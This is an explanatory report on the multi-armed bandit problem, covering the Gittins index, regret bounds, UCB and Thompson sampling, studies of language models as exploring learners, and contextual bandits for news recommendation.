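# The multi-armed bandit problem and the exploration–exploitation dilemma

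## The problem and the Gittins index

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and can learn about an option only by using it. A doctor choosing between two drugs for the same illness faces this problem, and so does a website choosing an advertisement for each visitor. The name comes from an imagined slot machine (a "one-armed bandit") with several arms, each paying out at random at its own rate. Lai and Siegmund (2018) explain this in *Herbert Robbins*, a memoir of the statistician who gave the problem its modern form.

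In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), Robbins considered a player who has two coins of unknown bias and n tosses. Before each toss she chooses which coin to use, and she earns $1 for each head and nothing for each tail. The problem is to choose the coins so that her expected total is as large as possible. William R. Thompson had posed much the same problem in 1933, out of an interest in how to plan research. He proposed a rule for dividing subjects between two treatments while there was still too little evidence to settle on either.

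Each option is an arm, and to pull an arm is to choose it once and see its reward; whoever does the choosing is the learner. Exploitation means pulling the arm that looks best on the present evidence. Exploration means pulling an arm for what it will teach, at some expected cost now. Suppose that coin A lands heads with probability 0.6 and coin B with probability 0.5, though the learner knows neither number. Coin B then has a gap of 0.1, the difference between the best arm's average reward and its own. The usual measure of failure is regret: the expected reward that the learner loses, over all rounds, by not always pulling the best arm. Since each pull of an arm costs that arm's gap on average,

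$$\text{regret} = \sum_{i} (\text{gap of arm } i) \times (\text{expected number of pulls of arm } i).$$

A learner who alternates between the coins for 10,000 rounds tosses B 5,000 times and has a regret of 500 heads. The goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero.

An ordinary clinical trial of fixed size differs from a bandit problem because its designers decide in advance how many patients get each drug, and the results along the way don't change the split. Robbins thought statisticians had confined themselves to such designs partly because people consulted them, if at all, only after the experiment was over. The bandit problem also differs from the problem of finding the best arm for later use, in which it doesn't matter how many tosses come up tails during the search. In Robbins's problem every toss counts,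 the player has no final decision to make, and the only difficulty is how to draw the sample.

The coins also stay the same whatever the learner does, and only her knowledge of them changes. In full reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation in which she makes her next choice, as a move in chess does. This makes optimal learning much harder to compute. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, call it intractable in the general case, whereas for bandits it takes relatively little computation.

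### Why pure exploitation fails

The obvious rule, called greedy, is to toss each coin once and then always toss whichever has the better average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, coin A shows tails on its only toss and coin B shows heads. A's average is then 0, and B's one head keeps its average above 0 for ever, so the learner never tosses A again. Each toss of B loses a tenth of a head on average, or about 1,000 heads over 10,000 tosses. Since this happens with probability 0.2, it adds about 200 heads to the expected regret. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a similar example, in which the greedy learner gets stuck on the worse arm with probability 1/4, and concludes that a few samples are never enough to discard an arm that might be the best.

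A longer warm-up reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. If the learner starts with three tosses of each coin, the chance of three tails from A and at least one head from B is 0.056, so the learner still loses about 56 heads on average in 10,000 tosses, and twice that in 20,000. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any fixed warm-up length, there are coins on which the greedy learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

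How bad this is in practice depends on how long the game lasts. When a greedy learner settles on the right arm, it avoids all the losses that exploring would bring, and *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) works out when that gain outweighs the losses on unlucky runs. Some background knowledge can also make the greedy rule succeed. If the learner knew that the two biases add up to 1.1, every toss of B would also be evidence about A, and a lucky start for B would not mislead it for long. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives an exact condition for this kind of success. Without such knowledge, failure seems to be the norm. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), a series of agents each control a fixed number of rounds and explore only for their own benefit. Learning can still fail, however many rounds each agent controls.

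Robbins looked for a rule whose average loss vanishes in the long run, and began with two that fall short. The first picks a coin at random and sticks to it, which loses up to 50 cents a toss on average. The loss is greatest when one coin always lands heads and the other never does. The second stays with a coin after heads and switches after tails, which reduces the worst long-run loss to 17.2 cents a toss. The improvement is smaller for the coins with heads probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, where Robbins's formula gives a loss of 4.4 cents a toss for the switching rule against 5 cents for the random coin, because a learner who remembers only the last toss can hardly tell two such similar coins apart.

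His remedy was to reserve a sparse set of rounds for each coin in advance, such as rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for A and 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on for B, and to toss the coin with the higher average so far in all other rounds. If play goes on for ever, each coin gets infinitely many tosses, so by the law of large numbers both averages converge to the true biases, and from some round on the better coin has the higher average. The reserved rounds also become a vanishing share of the total (199 of the first 10,000 in this schedule). The average loss per toss therefore goes to zero, whatever the two coins' biases are. Robbins left open which rule is best for a given number of tosses.

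### The Gittins index

John Gittins surprised people in the 1970s by finding an exact solution to a slightly different problem. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber repeats Peter Whittle's story of one eminent colleague asking another what he would say if told that the problem had been solved. The other replies that the problem is "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

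Gittins, whose best-known paper on the subject dates from 1979, assumed the learner starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of each arm's unknown payoff. As rewards come in, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. Gittins also discounted delayed rewards. A reward one round away counts β times its face value, a reward two rounds away β² times, and so on, where the discount factor β is below 1. Play never ends, and the learner tries to maximize the expected discounted total.

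Solving this directly means computing over every combination of records that the arms could have, and ten arms with a hundred possible records each have 10²⁰ combinations. Gittins proved that it is optimal to give each arm a number that depends only on its own record and to pull the arm with the highest number in every round. A rule of this form is called an index rule. Because each arm's number can be computed separately, the work grows only in proportion to the number of arms, as Russo (2023) points out in *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization*.

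One definition of the index takes the arm by itself. Suppose the learner pulls this arm and no other, and quits according to a stopping rule τ, meaning a rule that uses only what she has seen so far. (Taking toast out when it starts to smoke is a stopping rule. Taking it out seven seconds before it smokes, the advice in a rhyme by David Kendall that Weber quotes, is not.) The index is the best ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that any stopping rule can achieve:

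$$G = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t r_t\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t\right]},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time t. The other definition sets the arm against a sure payment of λ in every round. For small λ the learner should try the arm, for large λ she should take the payment, and the index is the λ at which she is indifferent.

The two definitions give the same number. Once the learner switches from the arm to the payment, she learns nothing more about the arm and has no reason to go back. Her gain from trying the arm first is therefore the expected discounted sum of $r_t - \lambda$ until she quits. Some stopping rule makes this gain positive exactly when λ is below the best ratio. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) treat comparing each uncertain option with an equally good certain one as the theory's central idea.

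Kleinberg (2017), in *Multi-Armed Bandits and the Gittins Index*, calculates the index for a simple arm. The arm is equally likely to pay 1 in every round or 0 in every round, so one pull reveals which type it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, receiving 1 per round forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The best plan is to pull once, then stay if the arm pays 1 and quit if it pays 0. The expected discounted reward is half of 10, or 5. The expected discounted time is 5.5 rounds, the average of 10 if the learner stays and 1 if the learner quits. The index is their ratio, 5/5.5, or about 0.91.

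So the arm is worth trying even against a sure 0.90 a round, though its expected reward is only 0.5 a round. The sure payment is worth 9 in total. Trying the arm is worth 9.05, of which 5 comes from the chance that it pays and 4.05 from the chance that it doesn't and the learner switches to the sure payment a round late. At a discount factor of 0.5, future rewards count for less and the index drops to 0.67.

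Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, called the difference between an arm's index and its expected immediate reward the learning component. Here it is 0.41 at the higher discount factor and 0.17 at the lower. Relative to expected reward, it is largest for arms that are unlikely to be good. If the same arm has one chance in a hundred of being the good kind, Kleinberg's formula gives an index of about 0.092 at a discount factor of 0.9, roughly nine times the expected reward. The learning component can also reverse a ranking. In a table of indices that Weber gives for drug trials, also at a discount factor of 0.9, a drug with a short record has an index of 0.5163 and one with a longer record has 0.5156, although the less tested drug's expected success rate is a few percentage points lower.

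### Why the highest index is best

Weber lists about twenty proofs, including his own from *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (1992), which needs hardly any algebra. It concerns a gambler who has to pay for each pull.

The fair charge of a single arm is the highest price per pull at which the gambler would still play at least once, given that she may quit whenever she likes. This is the Gittins index again, with a price in place of the sure payment. If the arm does badly enough that its index falls below the price, she wants to quit. Suppose the casino then lowers the price to the new index, just enough to keep her playing, and never raises it when the arm does well. The price at any moment, which Weber calls the prevailing charge, is then the lowest index the arm has had so far.

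For the arm that always pays 1 or always pays 0, the charge starts at 0.91. If the first pull pays 0, the charge drops to 0. If it pays 1, the charge stays at 0.91 and the gambler makes a profit of 0.09 on every later round. She expects to lose 0.41 on the first pull and to win it back later, so on average she breaks even.

Now suppose she chooses among several arms and pays the prevailing charge of whichever she pulls. The charges let her break even at best on each arm, so she can't expect a profit overall. Under any policy, her expected discounted reward is therefore at most the expected discounted total of the charges she pays.

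It remains to find the policy under which the gambler pays the most in charges. Each arm's future outcomes can be treated as written in advance on a pile of cards, so a policy decides only the order in which cards are drawn from the piles. Within a pile the charges never rise. In Weber's example, one arm has charges of 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another has 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Earlier payments count for more, so the discounted total is largest with the biggest charges first: 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. Always pulling the arm with the highest prevailing charge produces this order, and so does always pulling the arm with the highest index.

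It remains to show that the index rule breaks even. A gambler falls short only if she leaves an arm while its index is above its prevailing charge, when she still has a profit to collect on it. Under the index rule she never does this, because an arm whose index has risen still has the highest index, so she keeps playing it. Her reward therefore equals her charges, which are already as large as any policy can make them, so no policy can earn more.

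### What the theorem needs

The proof relies on four assumptions. The arms must be independent, and an unpulled arm must not change; otherwise the cards in one pile would depend on what the gambler does with the others. She must pull only one arm at a time. Discounting must be geometric, with the same factor for every round of delay, so that an arm's index depends on its record and not on the current round.

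Kleinberg calls the theorem "beautiful but non-robust" and lists changes that break it, including correlated priors, delayed feedback, switching costs and a fixed number of rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Robbins's problem, which has a fixed number n of equally valuable tosses. The independence requirement can be relaxed slightly. Wang (2023), in *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations*, proved that conditional independence is enough.

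Kleinberg derives from the theorem that if an arm is the right choice out of ten, it remains the right choice after some of the other nine are removed. This can be false when the arms are correlated and the theorem's assumptions fail, since the arm may have been worth pulling only for what it revealed about one of the removed arms.

Restless bandits are the best-known case that the theorem does not cover. In Whittle's model, arms can change even when they are not played, as a machine keeps wearing out while the mechanic repairs another. The model fits many more real problems, but index rules are generally no longer optimal for it, as *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) recounts. Whittle still proposed an index rule. It imposes a charge for playing an arm, finds the charge at which playing and resting are equally good in the arm's current state, and plays the arms for which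 that charge is highest. Each state must have only one such charge, a condition called indexability. If arms change only when played, the rule reduces to the Gittins index. Otherwise it is a heuristic, and Whittle conjectured that it approaches the optimum in a suitable limit.

A bandit problem with a fixed number of rounds is a restless problem, because the time left runs down for every arm whether or not the learner pulls it. Niño-Mora uses this in *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem* to construct an index rule for problems like Robbins's. Scully and Terenin think people give up on the Gittins index too quickly when its optimality proof no longer applies. They point to problems in queueing and in optimizing functions that take a lot of time or money to evaluate, where rules based on the index perform very well.

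### Optimal learners who never find out

Even where the theorem holds, an optimal learner may settle on the worse arm forever. Suppose the learner knows that coin B lands heads half the time, while her prior for coin A treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A's true chance of heads is 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.9. She should try A. But with probability 0.16 its first two tosses are tails, and the mean of her posterior for A's chance of heads is then 1/4. She would therefore expect a quarter of a head less from one more toss of A than from a toss of B.

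At best, this one toss would reveal A's bias exactly, and she could switch to A for good if it turned out better than B. Averaged over her posterior, that option is worth 1/64 of a head per round. The later rounds have a total weight of 9, so the option is worth about 0.14. That is less than 0.25, so she chooses B. She then stays with B, because she already knows its bias and tossing it teaches her nothing about A.

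She has made no mistake by her own standard. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entire future weighs as much as ten rounds, so a gap of 0.1 loses her one head in discounted terms. Her regret, however, grows by a tenth of a head every round, forever. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, note that with independent arms and discounted rewards there is always some chance of staying with a worse arm forever, so the optimal strategy has infinite expected regret in the long run. They take this as a warning to anyone who discounts the future but takes advice from the literature on minimizing regret. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much wider class of problems and found that a learner's beliefs eventually settle, though not necessarily on the truth, and that complete learning is optimal only in some cases.

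More patient learners explore more. Russo shows that for normally distributed rewards, as the discount factor approaches 1, the index approaches a high quantile of the learner's posterior for the arm's average reward. A very patient learner therefore ranks the arms by how good each could still plausibly be, which is also the principle behind upper confidence bounds.

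## Regret, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

The Gittins index needs a prior and a discount factor. A learner who has neither may still want a rule that does well over n equally valuable tosses, whatever the coins' biases. Robbins showed in 1952 that her average loss can go to zero as n grows, but not how fast. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) showed that even the best rule that works on all coins must toss a worse coin a number of times that grows with the logarithm of n.

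### The Lai–Robbins bound

A policy is a rule for choosing which arm to pull given the record so far. The theorem covers only consistent policies, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $n$ (even $n^{0.01}$) for every possible pair of biases. It can't cover every policy, because "always toss A" has no regret when A is the better coin. Consistency is a stricter condition than sublinear regret. Robbins's schedule of reserved rounds doesn't meet it, because the number of reserved tosses of the worse coin alone grows like the square root of $n$.

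The theorem also needs a measure of how hard it is to tell two coins apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin of bias p and a coin of bias q is

$$d(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

It is the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one toss of the p coin gives against the hypothesis that its bias is q. If $N_i(n)$ is the number of pulls of arm i in n rounds, $\mu_i$ its average reward and $\mu^*$ the best arm's, then under any consistent policy every worse arm satisfies

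$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{E[N_i(n)]}{\ln n} \ge \frac{1}{d(\mu_i,\mu^*)}.$$

Multiplying the bound on each arm's expected number of pulls by that arm's gap, then summing over the arms, gives the bound on regret. Lai and Robbins proved this for rewards whose distribution is known except for one parameter, such as coin flips with an unknown probability of heads. Later work extended it to much wider classes of distributions.

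For the coins that land heads with probability 0.6 and 0.5, the divergence d(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.0204. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so the formula gives about 450 tosses of the worse coin and a regret of about 45 heads.

The proof compares this pair of coins with a nearby pair on which the same policy would have to behave differently. In the second pair, A keeps its bias of 0.6, but B is slightly better than A, at 0.601. Only tosses of B can distinguish the two pairs. A record of m tosses of B that looks typical for a bias of 0.5 is less probable under 0.601 by a factor of roughly $e^{-0.02m}$. If a policy tosses B only half as often as the theorem requires, this factor is about $e^{-\frac{1}{2}\ln n}$, or $1/\sqrt{n}$. So when B is the better coin, it still has a chance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of producing the same record, after which the policy rarely tosses it again. The policy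 then makes about n mistakes with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$, or $\sqrt{n}$ mistakes on average, which means it isn't consistent. It makes fewer mistakes on the original coins only because it stops tossing B before ruling out that B is better.

The bound is asymptotic, so it is easy to read too much into the figure of 45. At 100 tosses the same formula gives 226 tosses of B, more than the total. The bound describes the slope that regret must eventually have, and a policy may well beat it for a particular n.

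The formula is also a poor guide when the gap is tiny. With biases of 0.51 and 0.5, it gives about 46,000 tosses of B in a game of 10,000, although a learner who tossed only B would lose just 100 heads. The relevant measure here is worst-case regret, the regret on whichever coins are hardest for the policy at that n. With K arms, no policy can keep it below a constant times $\sqrt{Kn}$. The square root is about 141 for two coins and 10,000 tosses. The hardest gaps are around $\sqrt{K/n}$, because a learner can miss a gap that small throughout the game while its mistakes still add up.

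Both rates can hold for the same policy because the logarithmic rate applies when the coins are fixed as n grows, while the square-root rate applies even when the coins can be chosen differently for each n. *A Minimalist Bayesian Framework for Stochastic Optimization* (2025), for example, proves both kinds of guarantee for a single policy, and its worst-case guarantee is within a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$ of the best possible.

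### Upper confidence bounds

A learner can come close to these limits by acting as if each arm were as good as the evidence still allows. Lai, in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, built rules of this kind in 1987 and showed that they are asymptotically optimal. The version that most people now learn first is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It works for any rewards between 0 and 1, and its guarantee holds at every n instead of only in the limit. The learner pulls each arm once, and from then on pulls the arm with the highest score

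$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average so far, $n_i$ the number of times she has pulled it, and t the total number of pulls.

Suppose she has tossed A 80 times with an average of 0.6, and B 20 times with an average of 0.5. A's bonus is 0.34 and B's is 0.68, so the scores are about 0.94 and 1.18, and she tosses B. The bonus is large enough to push B's score above 1, the highest possible average. If B is worse, more tosses will shrink its bonus and she will return to A.

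The argument for this optimism starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value. At time t, an arm's average misses its true mean by more than the bonus, in a given direction, with probability at most $t^{-4}$. Leave those rare failures aside. The best arm's score is then at least its true mean, so a worse arm can win only if its own score reaches that high. But the worse arm's average exceeds its true mean by at most one bonus, and its score adds another, so two bonuses must cover the gap. Once the learner has pulled the arm more than $8\ln n/\text{gap}^2$ times, they no longer do, and she stops pulling it. The failures add only a constant, which gives the bound of Auer and colleagues:

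$$\text{regret} \le \sum_{i:\,\text{gap}_i>0}\frac{8\ln n}{\text{gap}_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i \text{gap}_i.$$

For the two coins and 10,000 tosses, the guarantee limits regret to about 737 heads, roughly sixteen times the Lai–Robbins figure of 45. A learner that simply alternates between the coins loses only 500, and the guarantee doesn't fall below that learner's loss until about 15,500 tosses. The rule itself does much better than its guarantee. It always pulls the arm with the higher score, so the two scores stay nearly level. A rough calculation on that basis gives B about 900 of the 10,000 tosses, for a regret of around 90.

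Much of the remaining excess regret comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the fact that the rewards are coin tosses. A refinement called KL-UCB scores each coin by the highest bias still consistent with its past tosses, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound in the limit of many tosses.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 rule explores by random sampling instead of by adding a bonus. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the rule for coins. The learner first treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S heads and F tails from a coin, her posterior for its bias is the Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, which peaks at the observed share of heads and narrows as tosses accumulate. Before each toss, she draws one random value from each coin's posterior, tosses the coin with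 the higher draw, and adds the result to that coin's record. If rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, she converts each one to a head or a tail before recording it, with the reward as the probability of heads.

This means she tosses each coin with the probability, under her posterior, that it is the better one. In the record above, A has 48 heads and 32 tails, and B has 10 of each. B's draw is higher about one time in five, so she tosses B with that probability, whereas UCB1 would toss it for certain. As B's record grows, its posterior narrows around 0.5 and high draws become rare.

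Researchers mostly ignored Thompson sampling for almost eighty years. It had no proof of good performance, and the literature valued such proofs, which were available for UCB rules. In 2011 Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li tested it for choosing advertisements and news articles and found it as good as the standard methods or better. In 2012 Shipra Agrawal and Navin Goyal proved that its regret grows at most logarithmically, and Emilie Kaufmann, Nathaniel Korda and Rémi Munos proved that it reaches the Lai–Robbins bound for 0-or-1 rewards. Although the rule uses a prior, these guarantees hold for every fixed pair of biases, so the learner doesn't have to believe the prior. In the worst case, its regret with Beta priors is at most of order $\sqrt{Kn\ln n}$.

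The choice between UCB1 and Thompson sampling depends mostly on practical matters. UCB1 always makes the same choice from the same record, so it is easier to audit, and it needs only a range for the rewards. Thompson sampling better suits a learner with prior knowledge, and it copes better when results arrive late. For example, with the record above, a website that updates its records overnight would show option B to every visitor all day under UCB1, but to only about a fifth of them under Thompson sampling.

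Neither UCB nor Thompson sampling has lower regret on every problem. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) compared them over 1,000 runs of 500 rounds each, on arms with rewards of 0 or 1. A UCB rule lost about 18 successes on average, Thompson sampling 26 and the greedy rule 49. But in about 1% of runs, the UCB rule never pulled the best arm in the second half, which never happened with Thompson sampling. A smaller exploration bonus lowers regret in most runs but occasionally leads to a run with high regret, so such comparisons depend as much on tuning as on the two methods.

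### Adversaries, and two questions settled in 2026

Everything so far assumes that each arm gives rewards at a fixed rate. If an adversary sets the rewards, the learner has to randomize, because an adversary who can predict her next pull can set that arm's reward to zero. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) drops all statistical assumptions. Regret is then measured against the best single arm in hindsight. Cesa-Bianchi explains in *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case* that randomized policies still achieve the $\sqrt{Kn}$ rate up to logarithmic factors.

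These rates have long been known for the basic problem, but researchers settled two related questions in 2026. One is how much a policy's behaviour varies between runs. Two runs with similar regret can divide their pulls very differently, which makes the data harder to analyse afterwards. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, define instability as the largest standard deviation of any arm's final pull count. They prove that worst-case regret times instability is at least a constant times $n^{3/2}$, under a condition on the policy's regret, and give a UCB rule that matches this bound up to a factor of ln K. A policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret therefore has, on some problems, pull counts that vary by an amount of order $n/\sqrt{K}$, which with two arms is a constant fraction of all $n$ pulls.

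The other question is about an adversarial problem in which the arms are points in d-dimensional space and the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the point. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ is achievable. *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with $d^{3/2}\sqrt{n}$ Regret* (2026) proves this up to logarithmic factors. The proof grew out of discussions with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The best lower bound is smaller by a factor of $d^{1/6}$, and the computation for each round grows as the game goes on.

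### Language models as learners

A language model can also play a bandit. The prompt describes the arms and past results, and the model chooses an arm. Nobody has built UCB1 into the model, so researchers have to test whether it explores. Early results were poor. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried 32 prompt designs in 2024, and Gurjar and colleagues report that only one produced robust exploration. It had GPT-4 reason step by step over a ready-made summary of past results.

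*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two assistants, who answered correctly with probability 0.6 and 0.5, the same probabilities as the coins in this report's running example. In 30 runs of 50 rounds each, GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B tended to settle on one assistant early and stay, often with the worse one. This result alone is weak evidence of a fault, because even a learner who tried each assistant 25 times would rank them wrongly about one time in five, and always choosing the worse one would lose only five correct answers on average over 50 rounds. The evidence against Qwen is stronger when the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.5, since it still frequently gave nearly all the questions to the worse assistant.

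Qwen's poor choices are partly due to errors in arithmetic. When the two assistants had success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, Qwen favoured the worse one in 50% of runs. This fell to 23% when Choi and colleagues put the UCB formula in the prompt, and to zero when a calculator supplied the scores.

Language models also bring something to the problem that UCB1 lacks, namely expectations about what the arms' names mean. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested this with three arms that paid 75, 50 and 25, without any noise, in games of about ten rounds. Some labels were random strings. Others ranked the arms ("Highest Reward" and so on), either correctly or with the top and bottom labels swapped. They scaled regret so that always choosing the best arm gives 0 and always choosing the worst gives 1, and averaged over ten runs per condition. In the version where the prompt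 openly describes a bandit problem, the results were:

| Learner | Random labels | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 (ignores labels) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

UCB1's regret of 0.15 comes from trying each arm once and then staying with the best. With correct labels, Qwen beat it by not exploring at all, which is a sensible use of good information. With swapped labels, Qwen again explored very little and usually stayed on an arm with a reward of 25, although trying each of the others once would have identified the best. This resembles a Bayesian learner with a strong prior, which has no reason to check a label if it is sure enough of it. Qwen's confidence seems too high, given how little reward it would have lost by checking.

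The rank labels affected Gemini much less, but misleading names raised its regret from 0.07 to 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation version, where the names were garments suited or unsuited to the weather. Each condition had only ten runs, and the comparison between models is not quite fair, since Austin and colleagues limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning (roughly a hundred words) and left Gemini unrestricted. Warning Qwen about misleading labels and instructing it to explore cut its regret from 0.79 to about 0.25 when the ranks were swapped, but raised it from 0 to about 0.17 when the labels were correct.

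That test included none of the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent models with published results on exploration, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are slightly older. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested these two and three others on choosing batches of chemistry and biology experiments from menus of 301 to about 159,000 candidates. The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, yet their choices clustered around candidates already in the record, and the reasoning models' stated wish to explore was almost unrelated to how novel their choices were. Explicitly instructing the models to explore made no difference in this study. With three labelled arms, it is obvious which are untried, but with thousands of candidates the model has to work out which parts of the menu it lacks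 information about.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found a similar weakness in a task that gave no rewards during sampling. Players sampled four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and then had to name the odd one out. Several models that reasoned at length matched people at drawing the right conclusion from their samples. All of these models chose their samples less well than people did, though for one the difference was not statistically significant.

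Akke and colleagues gave their models a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each candidate, but it helped only partly. When they also removed the raw record of past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from those results only through the tool, the models sought out uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling does. Their results still did not reliably improve, possibly because searching close to the best known candidate was the better strategy on some of the datasets.

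## Contextual bandits and recommender systems

A news site can get more clicks by showing different articles to different readers than by using UCB1 to find the one article that most readers click. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a context before each choice, which is information about the current case, such as a reader's age and reading history. The learner then pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, treat articles as the arms and a click as a reward of 1. They point out that a male teenager is much more likely to want an article about iPods than one about retirement plans.

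The best single arm is now too low a standard, so regret instead compares the learner with the best policy in some class, where a policy says which arm to choose in each context. The class has to be limited because most contexts will rarely recur. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each reader already give about a million possible contexts, so the learner has to apply what she learns from one reader to similar ones. A richer class may contain a better policy, but finding it takes more data.

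### LinUCB

Li and colleagues assumed that each article's chance of a click is a weighted sum of the reader's features. Their algorithm, LinUCB, extends upper confidence bounds to this setting. If the vector x holds the reader's features, it picks the article a with the highest score

$$x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}, \qquad A_a = D_a^\top D_a + I.$$

The first term is the predicted click rate. Its weights $\hat\theta_a$ come from ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on the readers who have already seen the article. The matrix $D_a$ has one row of features for each of those readers, and I is the identity matrix, so $A_a$ records how often the learner has shown the article to each kind of reader. The square root is large when the current reader is unlike the earlier ones, and α sets how much this counts.

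Suppose the features record only whether a reader is a teenager or a retiree, and that 99 teenagers and 3 retirees have seen the article. Then $A_a$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bonus is α/√100 = 0.1α for the next teenager and α/√4 = 0.5α for the next retiree, so the learner keeps exploring the article with retirees after mostly stopping with teenagers.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB, a contextual bandit algorithm, using visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009. For a random share of visits, Yahoo picked the featured article at random from a pool that editors maintained. The researchers condensed over a thousand facts about each reader into six numbers, tuned their algorithms on one day's visits and evaluated them on about 36 million visits from a later week. LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the readers' features, and its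 advantage was larger when data were scarcer.

### Judging a policy from another policy's records

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB by replaying the records of those visits, without showing its choices to any visitor. For each visit, they checked which article LinUCB would have picked. If Yahoo had shown that article, they kept the visit and the record of whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise they discarded the visit. Because Yahoo had given every article the same chance of being shown, the kept visits are a fair sample of what LinUCB would have encountered. The method is wasteful, since with K articles it keeps only about one visit in K.

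Inverse propensity weighting does the same job when the old policy gave the arms unequal chances. It divides each reward by the probability with which the old policy chose that arm in that context. Suppose a site wants to know what share of its readers would click an article if everyone saw it, and has these records:

| Readers | Visits | Chance of seeing the article | Times shown | Clicks | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
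|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Retirees | 500 | 0.5 | 250 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

The raw click rate is 20 in 300, or 6.7%, which is too low because the old policy showed the article mostly to retirees, who click on it less often. The weighted estimate is 120 in 1,000, or 12%, halfway between the teenagers' 20% and the retirees' 4%. It is also noisier, since one more click from a teenager would raise it by a percentage point.

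If the old policy had never shown the article to teenagers, the weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The records would then fit any click rate among teenagers from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from 2% to 52%, and more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range. A model of teenagers' behavior could supply the missing rate, but the estimate would then depend on the model. Li and colleagues avoided simulators for this reason. LinUCB's own records have a similar defect because, although it explores, it chooses deterministically, as UCB1 does, so its choice probabilities are all 0 or 1. Thompson sampling chooses randomly, so others can later use its choice probabilities to weight the records.

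### What exploration finds on large platforms

A recommender that only exploits can get stuck like the greedy learner with two coins, since it gets no clicks on items it doesn't show. The benefit of exploring is hard to measure in an experiment that splits only the users, because a video that the exploring group discovers soon turns up in the other group's feeds. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, therefore split the videos as well as the users on a large short-video platform. In one half, the platform reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos until they had enough positive interactions. Over three months, 48% more videos in that half than in the other got over 10,000 positive interactions, and 54% more got over ten million.

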